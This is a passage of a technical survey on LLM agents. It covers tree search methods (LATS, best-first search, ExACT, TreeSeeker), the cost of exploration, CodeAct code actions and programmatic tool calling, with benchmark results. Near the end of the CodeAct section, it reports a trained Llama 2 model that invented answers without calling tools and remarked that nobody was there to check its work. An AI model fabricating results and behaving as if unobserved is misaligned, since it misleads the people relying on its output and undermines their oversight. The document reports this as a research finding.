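$\text{LM}(s)$ is the model's own rating, and $\text{SC}(s)$ is higher if the model proposed the same action several times. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, LATS computes the rating after the environment has responded, so the rating of a hotel search can reflect that it returned nothing.

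*Simulation* continues from the most promising node until the task ends. LATS does this by taking real actions in the environment, whereas a Go program would use its own model of the game, so the term is somewhat misleading. If the task succeeds, the search stops.

Otherwise, *backpropagation* adds the result $r$ to the average score of every node on the path:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{V_{\text{old}}(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}$$

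If the third attempt with the breakfast filter fails completely, the filter's average falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Its upper-confidence value is then 1.19, below the price filter's 1.31, so the program returns to the price filter. Finally, in the *reflection* step, the model writes a critique of the failed attempt, as in Reflexion. Both the agent and the evaluator read this critique in later attempts.

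Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, with up to 50 trajectories per question for the methods that sample repeatedly:

| Method | From memory (%) | With Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought, or one ReAct run | 34 | 32 |
| ReAct, best of 50 runs | – | 38 |
| Reflexion | – | 51 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 55 | 39 |
| RAP | 60 | 54 |
| LATS | 62 | 63 |

LATS scored 71% when it started from memory and switched to Wikipedia after a failure. However, the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right, so the 32% score comes from one attempt and the 63% from as many as 50 graded ones. The best of 50 ReAct runs, at 38%, is a fairer baseline, and even 250 runs reached only 42%. The tree and the critiques therefore improved results beyond what extra guesses alone achieved. But access to Wikipedia added only one point to LATS, which suggests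 that much of its gain came from the graded feedback.

LATS scored 37% without the model's ratings, so the search depended heavily on them. Removing the critiques lowered the score only to 58%, a drop of about one standard error on 100 questions. The scores are a bit uncertain because the paper lists Tree of Thoughts with Wikipedia at 39% in one place and 49% in another. Successful LATS searches used an average of about 173,000 tokens.

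On 50 WebShop instructions, LATS raised the average score from 53.8 to 75.9 and complete successes from 28% to 38%, which is only five more instructions. The search could run up to 30 trajectories per instruction, and each trajectory ends when the agent buys something, so in a real shop the agent could have bought 30 products to find one that matched.

On HumanEval, where the agent wrote its own tests, LATS scored 83.8% with GPT-3.5, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion. Tree search added little with the stronger GPT-4, where LATS scored 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%, a difference of about three problems out of 164.

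Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs more computation than ReAct or Reflexion and requires an environment that can return to earlier states. They argue that for many language tasks the program can do this by pasting back the earlier text. This works for Wikipedia lookups, but not for a website that the agent's actions have changed.

### Best-first search on copies of real websites

Koh and colleagues tested tree search on more realistic sites. WebArena has 812 tasks on private copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require understanding images, on copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. Their program searches from the agent's current page before it commits to a course of action:

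```
frontier = [current state]
until 20 states have been visited:
    state = the state in frontier with the highest priority
    value = average of 20 judgements of state
    if value is the highest so far: best = state
    if value reaches the threshold: stop
    if state is less than 5 steps deep:
        add the results of 5 possible actions to frontier,
            with value as their priority
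go to best
```

The program finds the five actions by sampling 20 replies from the model and keeping the most frequent ones. GPT-4o judges 20 times whether the task has succeeded (1), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0), and the average of these scores is the state's value. New states take their parent's value as their priority until the program visits them, because evaluating them immediately would require more resets.

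This is *best-first search*. It has no bonus for rarely visited states, so it relies even more on the evaluator than LATS does. Unlike LATS in the HotpotQA test, it gets no outside information about whether it has succeeded.

| Benchmark | Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B with image captions | 7.6 | 16.7 |
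| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | 10.1 |

These agents could commit to at most five actions. When GPT-4o was allowed 30 actions but no search, it scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena and 13.1% on WebArena, so allowing more actions did not make up for the lack of search. In one task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the home page and lost track. With search, it tried several routes, abandoned the bad ones and found the second product.

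On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% when looking only one step ahead, and 37.0% with the full search. Generating several complete runs and choosing the best one leveled off at about 30%, so checking intermediate states was useful here. The full search scored 28.5% with one judgement per state instead of 20, and 43.5% with the benchmark's true success signal as the evaluator. Better evaluation could therefore have helped, but on most tasks the search never reached a solution.

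Both sets of results are now out of date. Humans solve 78% of WebArena tasks, according to Koh and colleagues, and current agents come close. In October 2026, the leaderboard operator Steel.dev listed 71.6% for OpAgent, which uses Gemini 3 Pro. Another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena*, has a May 2026 entry of 75.7% for an agent called cotomi Act. The same agent scored 74.4% without extra computation during the test, a difference of only about 11 tasks. Agents have more room to improve on *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, where the best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 37.0% within 50 steps.

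### Teaching the model to search

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, replaced best-first search with Monte Carlo tree search and made two additions. The evaluator became a debate, in which one call to GPT-4o argues that a state is promising, another argues that it isn't, and a third decides. The agent also compares the page it expected after a bad action with the page it got, saves the lesson and retrieves it when it meets a similar situation in later tasks. The following results are for two of the VisualWebArena sites, with token use relative to ReAct:

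| Method | Classifieds: tokens | Classifieds: success (%) | Shopping: tokens | Shopping: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1× | 28.6 | 1× | 23.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 3.2× | 30.7 | 4.3× | 29.2 |
| Best-first search | 4.2× | 33.8 | 5.1× | 30.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 7.2× | 37.6 | 8.9× | 29.4 |
| ExACT's search | 7.4× | 41.0 | 10.1× | 32.3 |

More search usually helped, but on the shopping site, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search used 75% more tokens than best-first search and solved slightly fewer tasks.

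ExACT also tries to make the external tree search unnecessary. The search builds a new tree at every step of a run. Yu and colleagues joined all the trees from a run into one long trajectory, including the failed branches and the returns to earlier pages, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 35 such trajectories. The trained model began to backtrack on its own. For example, when a search for a coffee maker returned a sofa, it switched from the search box to the category filters.

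They report that this model kept 87% of the search's performance (27.8% against 32.1% on the classifieds tasks) while using less than half the tokens. But the 27.8% includes tasks the model had trained on, where it succeeded 80% of the time. On new tasks it succeeded 18.6% of the time, while the untrained model solved 22.2% of all the tasks. The new tasks were probably harder, since the researchers had picked training runs in which the search seemed to succeed, but it still isn't clear how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Training on the failed branches does seem better than training only on the actions the search finally chose, which gave 12.4% on new tasks.

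### Branches that only read

Exploration is much easier when an agent is only searching the web for information, because reading a page doesn't change it. To leave one line of inquiry and return to another, the agent only has to restore its own notes. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around this, which splits a question into subgoals and keeps a tree of possible approaches for each one, with separate notes on the evidence and problems from each approach.

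In every round, the model considers three operations for each open subgoal: continuing a promising branch, exploring an alternative, or pruning a branch and returning to an earlier point. It rates each operation's value $V$, uncertainty $U$ and risk $R$ as low, medium or high, which count as 0, 1 and 2. The rule is to choose the operation with the highest

$$\psi = V + U - R$$

Continuing scores 2 if it has high value, low uncertainty and low risk. An alternative with medium value, high uncertainty and low risk scores 3, so the agent explores it. Uncertainty serves the same purpose as the exploration term in LATS, but it comes from the model's judgement rather than visit counts. When the agent prunes a branch, it keeps a short note on what went wrong. In one run, the agent kept mixing up prefectures and counties in a branch about Xinjiang, and its note recorded this for the next attempt.

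Shi and colleagues compared several systems on three benchmarks of hard web research questions, all with GPT-5.2. For BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, they used samples of 100 questions. The token counts and tool calls are averages for XBench-DeepSearch:

| System | XBench-DeepSearch (%) | BrowseComp (%) | BrowseComp-ZH (%) | Tokens | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | 31.0 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 1,365,000 | 25 |
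| IterResearch | 44.0 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 409,000 | 18 |
| Flash-Searcher | 50.7 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 1,475,000 | 90 |
| TreeSeeker | 56.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 1,416,000 | 72 |

TreeSeeker beat Flash-Searcher, which explores alternative approaches on a fixed schedule, by three to six points while using slightly fewer tokens. These leads are consistent but modest for samples of this size. When TreeSeeker could only continue its existing branches, its XBench score fell from 56.3% to 48.0%, so opening and abandoning branches seems to matter. Only 5% of its decisions were to prune a branch, so most of this loss may come from not exploring new ones.

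LATS did worse than IterResearch, which follows a single line of research and used less than a third as many tokens. One possible reason is that LATS gets no feedback in these tasks on whether an answer is right, whereas it did in the HotpotQA environment.

The choice of model mattered far more than the search method. With GPT-4.1, TreeSeeker scored 23.0%, 7.7% and 20.3%, about two points ahead of Flash-Searcher. Shi and colleagues also list published scores for OpenAI's o3, an older model than GPT-5.2. It scored 68%, 55% and 59%, beating TreeSeeker on all three benchmarks. Those scores come from other studies with different tools and, for BrowseComp, different question sets, but they suggest that an agent can do well at this kind of research without an explicit tree.

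### When exploring is worth the cost

If an ordinary run costs $C_0$ and succeeds with probability $p_0$, and a search costs $C_1$ and succeeds with probability $p_1$, each additional success costs

$$\frac{C_1 - C_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

Across all of VisualWebArena, ExACT's search used 9.3 times as many tokens as an agent without search and raised success from 21.9% to 33.7%. Each additional solved task therefore took as many extra tokens as about 70 runs without search. On XBench, TreeSeeker uses about 8.2 million more tokens than IterResearch for each additional correct answer, the equivalent of 20 IterResearch runs. Using that many tokens can make sense for fixing a software bug that would take an engineer a day, but hardly for finding a slightly cheaper hotel.

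The same calculation explains why voting over many chains is now rarely worthwhile on easier tasks. Voting can correct few errors when the samples nearly always agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that sampling 20 chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised HotpotQA accuracy by 0.4% but used about 20 times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved 98% of MATH-500 with one chain, and 15 chains brought it to 99.6%.

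For agents with tools, neither extending a run nor adding parallel runs is always the better use of a budget. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* reports that extending a single run tends to leave alternatives unexplored, while parallel runs waste money by repeating the same tool calls. Using extra computation only on difficult steps seems more efficient. On WebArena Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, Wizwand's *Web agent task completion on WebArena Lite* lists 43.2% for majority voting, using 920,000 tokens. CATTS, which decides when to use more computation based on how closely matched the candidates are, reached 47.9% with 405,000 tokens.

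None of these calculations include the consequences of the actions. Koh and colleagues recommend that an agent on a live site not explore *destructive* actions, which are hard to undo, such as placing an order. A developer can block certain pages by hand or train a classifier to recognize such actions. But search increases the risk from the classifier's mistakes, because the agent tries more actions. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being destructive and getting past the classifier, an agent that tries 20 actions before each step has an 18% chance of at least one accident per step, compared with 1% for an agent that acts without searching.

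Retrying the whole task doesn't avoid the problem. If the first attempt booked the wrong room, the second starts with that booking still in place, and the agent may end up paying for two rooms. Choosing the best of several complete runs is worse, because every run has to finish before the program can compare them.

How much an agent can explore depends on how easily it can undo a step. In programming, it can usually restore the files and run the tests again, so both search and retries are practical. On a booking site, it can compare hotels freely and perhaps reserve a room with free cancellation, as long as it cancels the room if it doesn't need it. If the payment is nonrefundable, the agent has to finish comparing before it pays, and it must pay only once.

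## Code as the form of action: CodeAct

In ReAct and the search methods built on it, an action is usually one command, such as a search or a click. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed that an agent write each action as a piece of Python code instead. A program runs the code in a Python interpreter, and the next observation is whatever the code prints, or the error message if it fails. They call the method CodeAct. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed self-consistency.)

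### The loop with an interpreter

The agent loop hardly changes:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    text = model(context)
    if text contains a block of code:
        observation = interpreter(code)
        append text and observation to context
    else:
        return text to the user
```

The tools are ordinary Python functions, and the prompt lists their names, arguments and results. As in ReAct, the model can write a thought before it acts. The paper's example prompt also tells the model not to put too much code in one block, so it reads some results before deciding what to do next.

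The interpreter stays open between actions, so later scripts can use variables from earlier ones. If $m_t$ is the content of the interpreter's memory at step $t$, running the code action $a_t$ produces an observation and a new memory:

$$(o_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) = \operatorname{run}(a_t, m_t)$$

Only $o_{t+1}$ enters the context. An agent can therefore load a table with a million rows, print the first five and process the rest without reading them. But the model can't see values it hasn't printed. Wang and colleagues warn that their agent may imagine the content of a variable instead of printing it.

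### Twelve calls or one script

The paper illustrates the method with an agent that looks for the cheapest country in which to buy a phone. Here is a simplified version with invented prices. The agent has to compare four countries using three tools: `local_price` looks up the price in local currency, `to_dollars` converts it and `add_tax` adds the country's sales tax. If it can make only one JSON tool call per turn, it needs twelve turns to get the four prices:

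```
 1  {"tool": "local_price", "args": ["United States"]}       -> 800
 2  {"tool": "to_dollars",  "args": [800, "United States"]}  -> 800
 3  {"tool": "add_tax",     "args": [800, "United States"]}  -> 864
 4  {"tool": "local_price", "args": ["Japan"]}               -> 110000
 5  {"tool": "to_dollars",  "args": [110000, "Japan"]}       -> 770
 6  {"tool": "add_tax",     "args": [770, "Japan"]}          -> 847
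 7  {"tool": "local_price", "args": ["Germany"]}             -> 750
 8  {"tool": "to_dollars",  "args": [750, "Germany"]}        -> 825
 9  {"tool": "add_tax",     "args": [825, "Germany"]}        -> 981.75
10  {"tool": "local_price", "args": ["India"]}               -> 60000
11  {"tool": "to_dollars",  "args": [60000, "India"]}        -> 720
12  {"tool": "add_tax",     "args": [720, "India"]}          -> 849.6
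```

The text format that Wang and colleagues tested has the same structure with less punctuation, so the fourth call would be `local_price, Japan`. With code, one action is enough:

```
final = {}
for country in ["United States", "Japan", "Germany", "India"]:
    price = local_price(country)
    dollars = to_dollars(price, country)
    final[country] = add_tax(dollars, country)
print(min(final, key=final.get), final)
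```

The script prints Japan and the four final prices. The loop is an example of *control flow*, which also includes if-statements. With 50 countries, the JSON agent would need 150 calls, while the script would only need a longer list.

The variables provide *data flow*, passing one tool's output directly to the next. The JSON agent has to copy the number 110000 from an observation into its next call, and if it dropped a zero, Japan would look far too cheap. In the script, `price` holds the number, so the model doesn't have to write it out.

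Some of the difference comes from allowing only one call per turn. The four price lookups don't depend on one another, so a scaffold that accepted several JSON calls at once could get all the final prices in three rounds.

Running everything in one script also has a drawback, because the model chooses all the steps before it sees any results. If `local_price` returned the price of the wrong phone for Japan, a JSON agent might notice in time, whereas the code agent would see only the final total. Such errors matter more when actions have lasting effects. For example, a faulty loop around a function that places orders could buy four phones before the model reads any output.

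### Libraries and error messages

A code action can also use existing software. In one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, the model has to find which cities in a table reached round 5, but it sees only the first five rows. It queries the full table through Python's SQLite library and gets Athens and Rome. A JSON agent could do the same only if a developer had given it a tool for database queries.

Python also reports what went wrong when code fails. In one run, a seven-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had trained was predicting the fuel economy of cars. Its code downloaded a table, but fitting a regression to the data raised an error. The agent replaced the question marks in the table with markers for missing values, and the regression then explained about 79% of the variation in the test data. It later used another error message to fix a chart.

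JSON tools can return error messages too, but Wang and colleagues point out that developers have to write them or pass them on from the underlying software. The detail in an error message can affect how well an agent recovers. A Python error usually identifies the faulty line, while ALFWorld's "Nothing happens" gives the agent almost no information about what went wrong.

Many mistakes don't raise an error. In another of the paper's examples, a solution to a programming problem ran normally but printed 8 where the sample answer was −1. The agent detected the mismatch and added a missing check, which it could do only because the problem came with sample answers. A wrong exchange rate in the phone script would produce a believable price without raising an error.

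### Forerunners

Several earlier systems had language models write programs to solve tasks. In program-aided reasoning (PAL, 2023), the model writes a program for a mathematics problem and an interpreter runs it to calculate the answer. Code as Policies (2022) has a model write programs that control a robot. Voyager (2023) plays Minecraft by writing functions and correcting them after they fail.

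Wang and colleagues argue that most such systems write one program and count the task as failed if it doesn't work the first time. CodeAct lets the agent act on the result of each piece of code. Voyager does revise its code, but it writes a complete function for each skill. A function for crafting a stone sword, for example, has to handle everything that might happen while looking for stone. A CodeAct agent can run one line to look for stone and then decide on the next step.

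Wang and colleagues credit TaskWeaver, a 2023 system, with being the first to use code as an agent's actions, but criticize it for offering only a few examples as evidence. Their own main contribution was to compare code with other formats on 17 models.

### Familiarity with code

Code might also suit language models because their training data contains so much of it. Wang and colleagues expected models to make fewer mistakes in Python than in JSON or text formats designed for tool calls, which appear much less often in that data.

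The survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that training on code also improves reasoning. On GSM8K, writing a chain of thought raised the score of a GPT-3 version without code training from 6.4% to 12.4%, and that of a later version trained on code from 15.6% to 46.9%. The versions may have differed in other ways, and the survey also cites a study of small models in which code training made a difference of less than three points.

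Yang and colleagues define code broadly enough to include WebGPT's fixed set of browser commands. Much of their case for code therefore applies to any format a program can execute, and this evidence does not favor Python over JSON in particular.

To test familiarity separately from loops and variables, Wang and colleagues had the models make single tool calls from API-Bank, an existing benchmark. A typical call adds a meeting to a calendar, and the model writes it as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text. A call counts as correct if running it gives the same result as the reference call. These are some of the scores:

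| Model | Python (%) | JSON (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.8 | 11.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.1 | 8.5 | 37.3 |
| Claude 2 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 73.4 |

Python was the best format for eight of the 17 models, JSON for five and text for four. JSON was the worst format for all eight open models but the best for both versions of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and other developers of closed models had trained their models specifically to produce JSON. If so, a model's familiarity with a format depends on how it was trained, and different training can make a different format work best.

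CodeLlama's results do not fit the familiarity argument well. It is Llama 2 with a lot of additional training on code, yet the 7B model did better with text than with Python, and its Python score was less than half that of the ordinary Llama 2. Its low scores in all three formats suggest that it had trouble following the instructions.

### Tasks that need several tools

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote M3ToolEval, a benchmark of 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. The tasks typically need several calls to several tools. The prompts contained instructions but no solved examples. In each turn, a model could either act or propose an answer, and the run ended after a correct answer or ten turns. If an answer was wrong, the model received that feedback and could try again in the remaining turns.

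| Model | Code (%) | JSON (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 67.1 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 51.2 | 26.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 22.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Instant | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20.7 | 18.3 | 7.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
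| Lemur 70B (open) | 13.4 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (open) | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The other six open models scored below 5% in every format. Code had the highest success rate for 10 of the 17 models, tied for the highest for two (one of them at zero), and had a lower rate than another format for five.

The abstract reports an advantage of "up to 20%" for code, which refers to GPT-4-1106, the best model tested. It solved 61 of the 82 tasks (74.4%) with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON. With so few tasks, the sampling error on the code result is about nine percentage points either way. Code's lead over text is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

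Averaged over the nine closed models, success was 38% with code, 29% with JSON and 24% with text, so a lead of about nine points over JSON summarizes these models better than the figure of 20 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 exceeded that figure, gaining 24.4 points over its next best format, whereas Claude Instant did 11 points worse with code than with JSON. For the eight open models, the averages were 4.6%, 4.0% and 3.4%, which are too low to show which format suits them.

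Wang and colleagues also write that the gains grow as models become more capable. This is partly true, because models that solve almost nothing can't gain much. But there is no clear pattern among the more capable models, since GPT-4-0613 gained only 11 points.

GPT-4-1106's results are the best evidence of what makes code useful. On single tool calls, the model scored six points lower with Python than with JSON, so greater familiarity with Python syntax can't explain its large gain from code on M3ToolEval. The likely reasons are loops, variables and the ability to do several things in one turn.

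The test's rules made that last ability especially valuable. The JSON and text agents could call only one tool per turn, so the phone task, with twelve calls and an answer, would take them 13 turns, and the limit was ten. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, has published agent runs on a smaller task that appears to come from M3ToolEval. The agent has to find which of three conversion rates gives the highest trade value, using one tool to convert a price, one to calculate a tariff and one to add the two. Applying every tool to every rate takes nine calls, which leaves one turn for the answer and none for correcting a mistake. An agent could skip some of the calls if it noticed that the tariff is always 10%, so the highest rate always gives the highest value. It isn't clear how many of the 82 tasks leave so few spare turns, or how much of the gap would remain with a higher limit or several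 JSON calls per turn.

GPT-4-1106 averaged 5.5 turns per task with code, compared with 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text. These averages include failed runs, which normally continue to the turn limit, so more failures raise a format's average. If every failed run took ten turns, successful runs averaged about 4.0 turns with code, 5.4 with JSON and 5.7 with text, so code still saved turns, but fewer than the overall averages suggest. Fewer turns do not necessarily mean less text, because a script is longer than a single call.

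### Training models on code actions

Because open models did so badly, Wang and colleagues built a training set, CodeActInstruct, with 7,139 trajectories of agents acting through code. The tasks come from five existing datasets:

| Source | Kind of task | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 2,031 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,732 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need a Wikipedia search | 1,664 |
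| WikiTableQuestions | Questions about tables | 1,065 |
| APPS | Programming problems | 647 |

GPT-3.5 and two Claude models produced most of the trajectories, and GPT-4 added 411 for problems that the others could not solve. Wang and colleagues wanted the trained model to learn from its errors, so they looked for runs in which an agent failed and then corrected itself. Their final filters removed less than 4% of the candidate runs. Earlier selection probably shaped the set more, because it had already limited the candidates to harder problems and to successful runs with more than two turns.

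They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on these trajectories together with about 69,000 general conversations and reasoning examples. To separate the two sources, they also trained a version without the code trajectories. These are the results for Mistral:

| Test | Mistral Instruct (%) | Trained without code trajectories (%) | Trained with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT, kinds of task in the training set | 18.8 | 32.9 | 57.4 |
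| MINT, other tasks | 9.7 | 23.0 | 32.4 |
| M3ToolEval | 0.0 | not reported | 12.2 |
| MiniWoB++ (text actions) | 0.5 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| ScienceWorld (text actions) | 4.0 | 17.0 | 15.9 |
| GSM8K | 43.3 | 59.5 | 58.0 |

On MINT, a benchmark in which agents can use Python over several turns, training on the code trajectories raised scores by 24.5 points on the kinds of task the trajectories covered but by only 9.4 points on the others. For Llama 2, the gains were 34.3 and 4.9 points. Much of what the models learned was therefore specific to the training tasks, though some of it carried over to other tasks.

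Wang and colleagues also present the trained model's ability to use text actions as a sign that it generalizes. The comparison suggests that this ability came from the general conversations, because Mistral did slightly better on both text-action tests without the code trajectories. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple computer tasks, Llama 2 scored 36.4% without the code trajectories and 25.5% with them.

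Llama 2 still solved none of the M3ToolEval tasks after training. When asked for the price of a "Legendary Wand", it called no tools and answered 12.34, the prompt's example of the answer format. After the program rejected this, the model answered 123.45 and added that nobody was there to check the work. Wang and colleagues suspect that such output comes from Llama 2's original training data, because they found nothing similar in their own.

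### Adoption in open agent software

Wang and colleagues published the training data, the models and a working chat system. For each chat session, their code starts a separate Jupyter server, which runs Python interactively, in a container. The server stays open to preserve variables between actions, and the container separates the agent's code from the rest of the computer.

OpenHands, a larger open-source project that Wang helped start, soon built its main software development agent, CodeActAgent, on CodeAct. Its actions can be shell commands as well as Python, which suits work that is mostly editing files and running tests.

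Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, took up the idea in smolagents, a general-purpose library for building agents. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) describes the library as supporting agents that write their actions in code. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* reproduces a figure from the CodeAct paper and gives similar reasons for preferring code. It adds the practical reason that a program can keep a generated image in a variable, while JSON has no obvious place to store it.

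According to its overview page, Hugging Face's *smolagents* library lets developers choose between `CodeAgent`, which writes Python and can run it in a sandbox, and `ToolCallingAgent`, which uses the usual JSON or text calls.

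## Code actions and JSON tool calls in current models

With CodeAct and smolagents, developers have to provide somewhere to run the model's code. Anthropic and OpenAI now run it for them, in a service both call *programmatic tool calling*. Developers still describe their tools in JSON, and the service presents the tools to the model as functions that a script can call.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the company's guide for developers, describes a procedure that amounts to this:

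```
model writes a script
start the script in a sandbox
until the script ends:
    when the script calls a tool:
        pause the script
        send the call to the developer's application
        give the result to the script and continue
return the script's output to the model
```

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what code can reach. Only the script runs there. A database query still runs on the developer's own systems, as it would after a JSON call, but its result goes to the script instead of the model's context.

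OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar service that uses JavaScript instead of Python. Each script starts in a fresh environment, whereas Anthropic's sandbox can stay open between requests and keep its files. The scripts can coordinate tools, but they have no direct network access and can't install packages. Unlike CodeAct's agents, they can't load a statistics library.

Developers choose for each tool whether the model may call it directly, from a script, or both. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude's web search tool run from code by default.

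### Checking 20 employees' expenses

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates the method with an agent that has to find out which members of a team exceeded their travel budget last quarter. One tool lists the team, another returns a person's expenses, and a third returns the budget for a job level. A simplified version of the script is:

```
team = get_team_members("engineering")
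limit = {}
for level in set(m["level"] for m in team):
    limit[level] = get_budget_by_level(level)["travel_limit"]
for m in team:
    total = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(m["id"], "Q3"))
    if total > limit[m["level"]]:
        print(m["name"], total, limit[m["level"]])
```

The team has 20 people with 50 to 100 expense items each. If there are three job levels, the task takes 1 + 20 + 3 = 24 tool calls, whatever the format. The number of model turns and the amount of data the model reads do depend on the format:

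| Format | Model turns, including the answer | Data the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| One JSON call per turn | 25 | 200 KB |
| Several JSON calls per turn | 3 | 200 KB |
| One script | 2 | 1 KB |

Anthropic estimates that a script like this saves 19 or more model turns, which assumes that the alternative is one call per turn. An agent that can request all the expenses at once needs only one turn more than the script. The saving in data doesn't depend on this, because JSON results enter the context either way. (The 200 KB is only a rough illustration, since the same post also puts the data at "50 KB+".)

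With one call per turn, the model also reprocesses the earlier results at every step. If each person's expenses are 10 KB, the model processes 10 KB after the first call, 20 KB after the second and so on, for a total of 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100 KB. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, so the cost doesn't grow as fast.

A script also adds up the amounts exactly, whereas a model reading 2,000 items may make a mistake. But, as with the wrong phone price in the CodeAct example, the model might miss a bad intermediate result. If the expenses tool also returned a laptop purchase, the script would count it toward the travel limit. The model also has to use the correct field names, `amount` and `travel_limit`, in the script before it has seen any results. Both companies advise developers to document what their tools return.

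### The savings Anthropic reports

Anthropic reports that code execution reduced token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, in a demonstration with the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. It attributes the reduction to loading fewer tool definitions. The agent browses a folder of tools and opens only the files it needs, instead of reading every definition at the start.

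An agent that makes JSON calls can also find tool definitions on demand. In its post on advanced tool use, Anthropic describes a search tool that does this without scripts and reduces the context at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The 98.7% figure is therefore poor evidence about how code actions compare with JSON calls.

Figures for web research are more informative. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that Claude improved by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens when it filtered search results with code before reading them. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6% and Sonnet 4.6 from 33.3% to 46.6%. On DeepSearchQA, which scores how complete and accurate a list of answers is, Opus rose from 69.8% to 77.3% and Sonnet from 52.6% to 59.4%. These four gains average 11 percentage points, and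 the relative improvement averages about 25%.

The basic search tools in this comparison load whole web pages into the context, so there is a lot for filtering to remove. Using fewer input tokens didn't always lower the cost. Anthropic found that price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus. Writing the filtering code takes output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

In other internal tests, Anthropic found that programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by 38% on project-management tasks with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, it left scores unchanged but cost about 8% more, because the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, which leaves a script little to combine, and the sandbox adds some overhead. Anthropic was measuring its own product in all of these tests, but the higher cost on τ²-bench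 is consistent with the explanation for the savings elsewhere.

### Fourteen models on the same function calls

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared JSON tool calls with code actions on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4). Each entry has a request, some function definitions and the correct calls. One request is for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The model either calls the function through JSON or writes a Python script that calls it, which runs once. An entry counts as correct if the model makes every required call with the right arguments.

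The table also includes two of their smaller tests, one with chains of dependent calls (52 entries) and one with 128 functions to choose from (31 entries). All figures are percentages.

| Model | BFCL: JSON | BFCL: code | Chains: JSON | Chains: code | 128 functions: JSON | 128 functions: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 | 87.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 80.6 |
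| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
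| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
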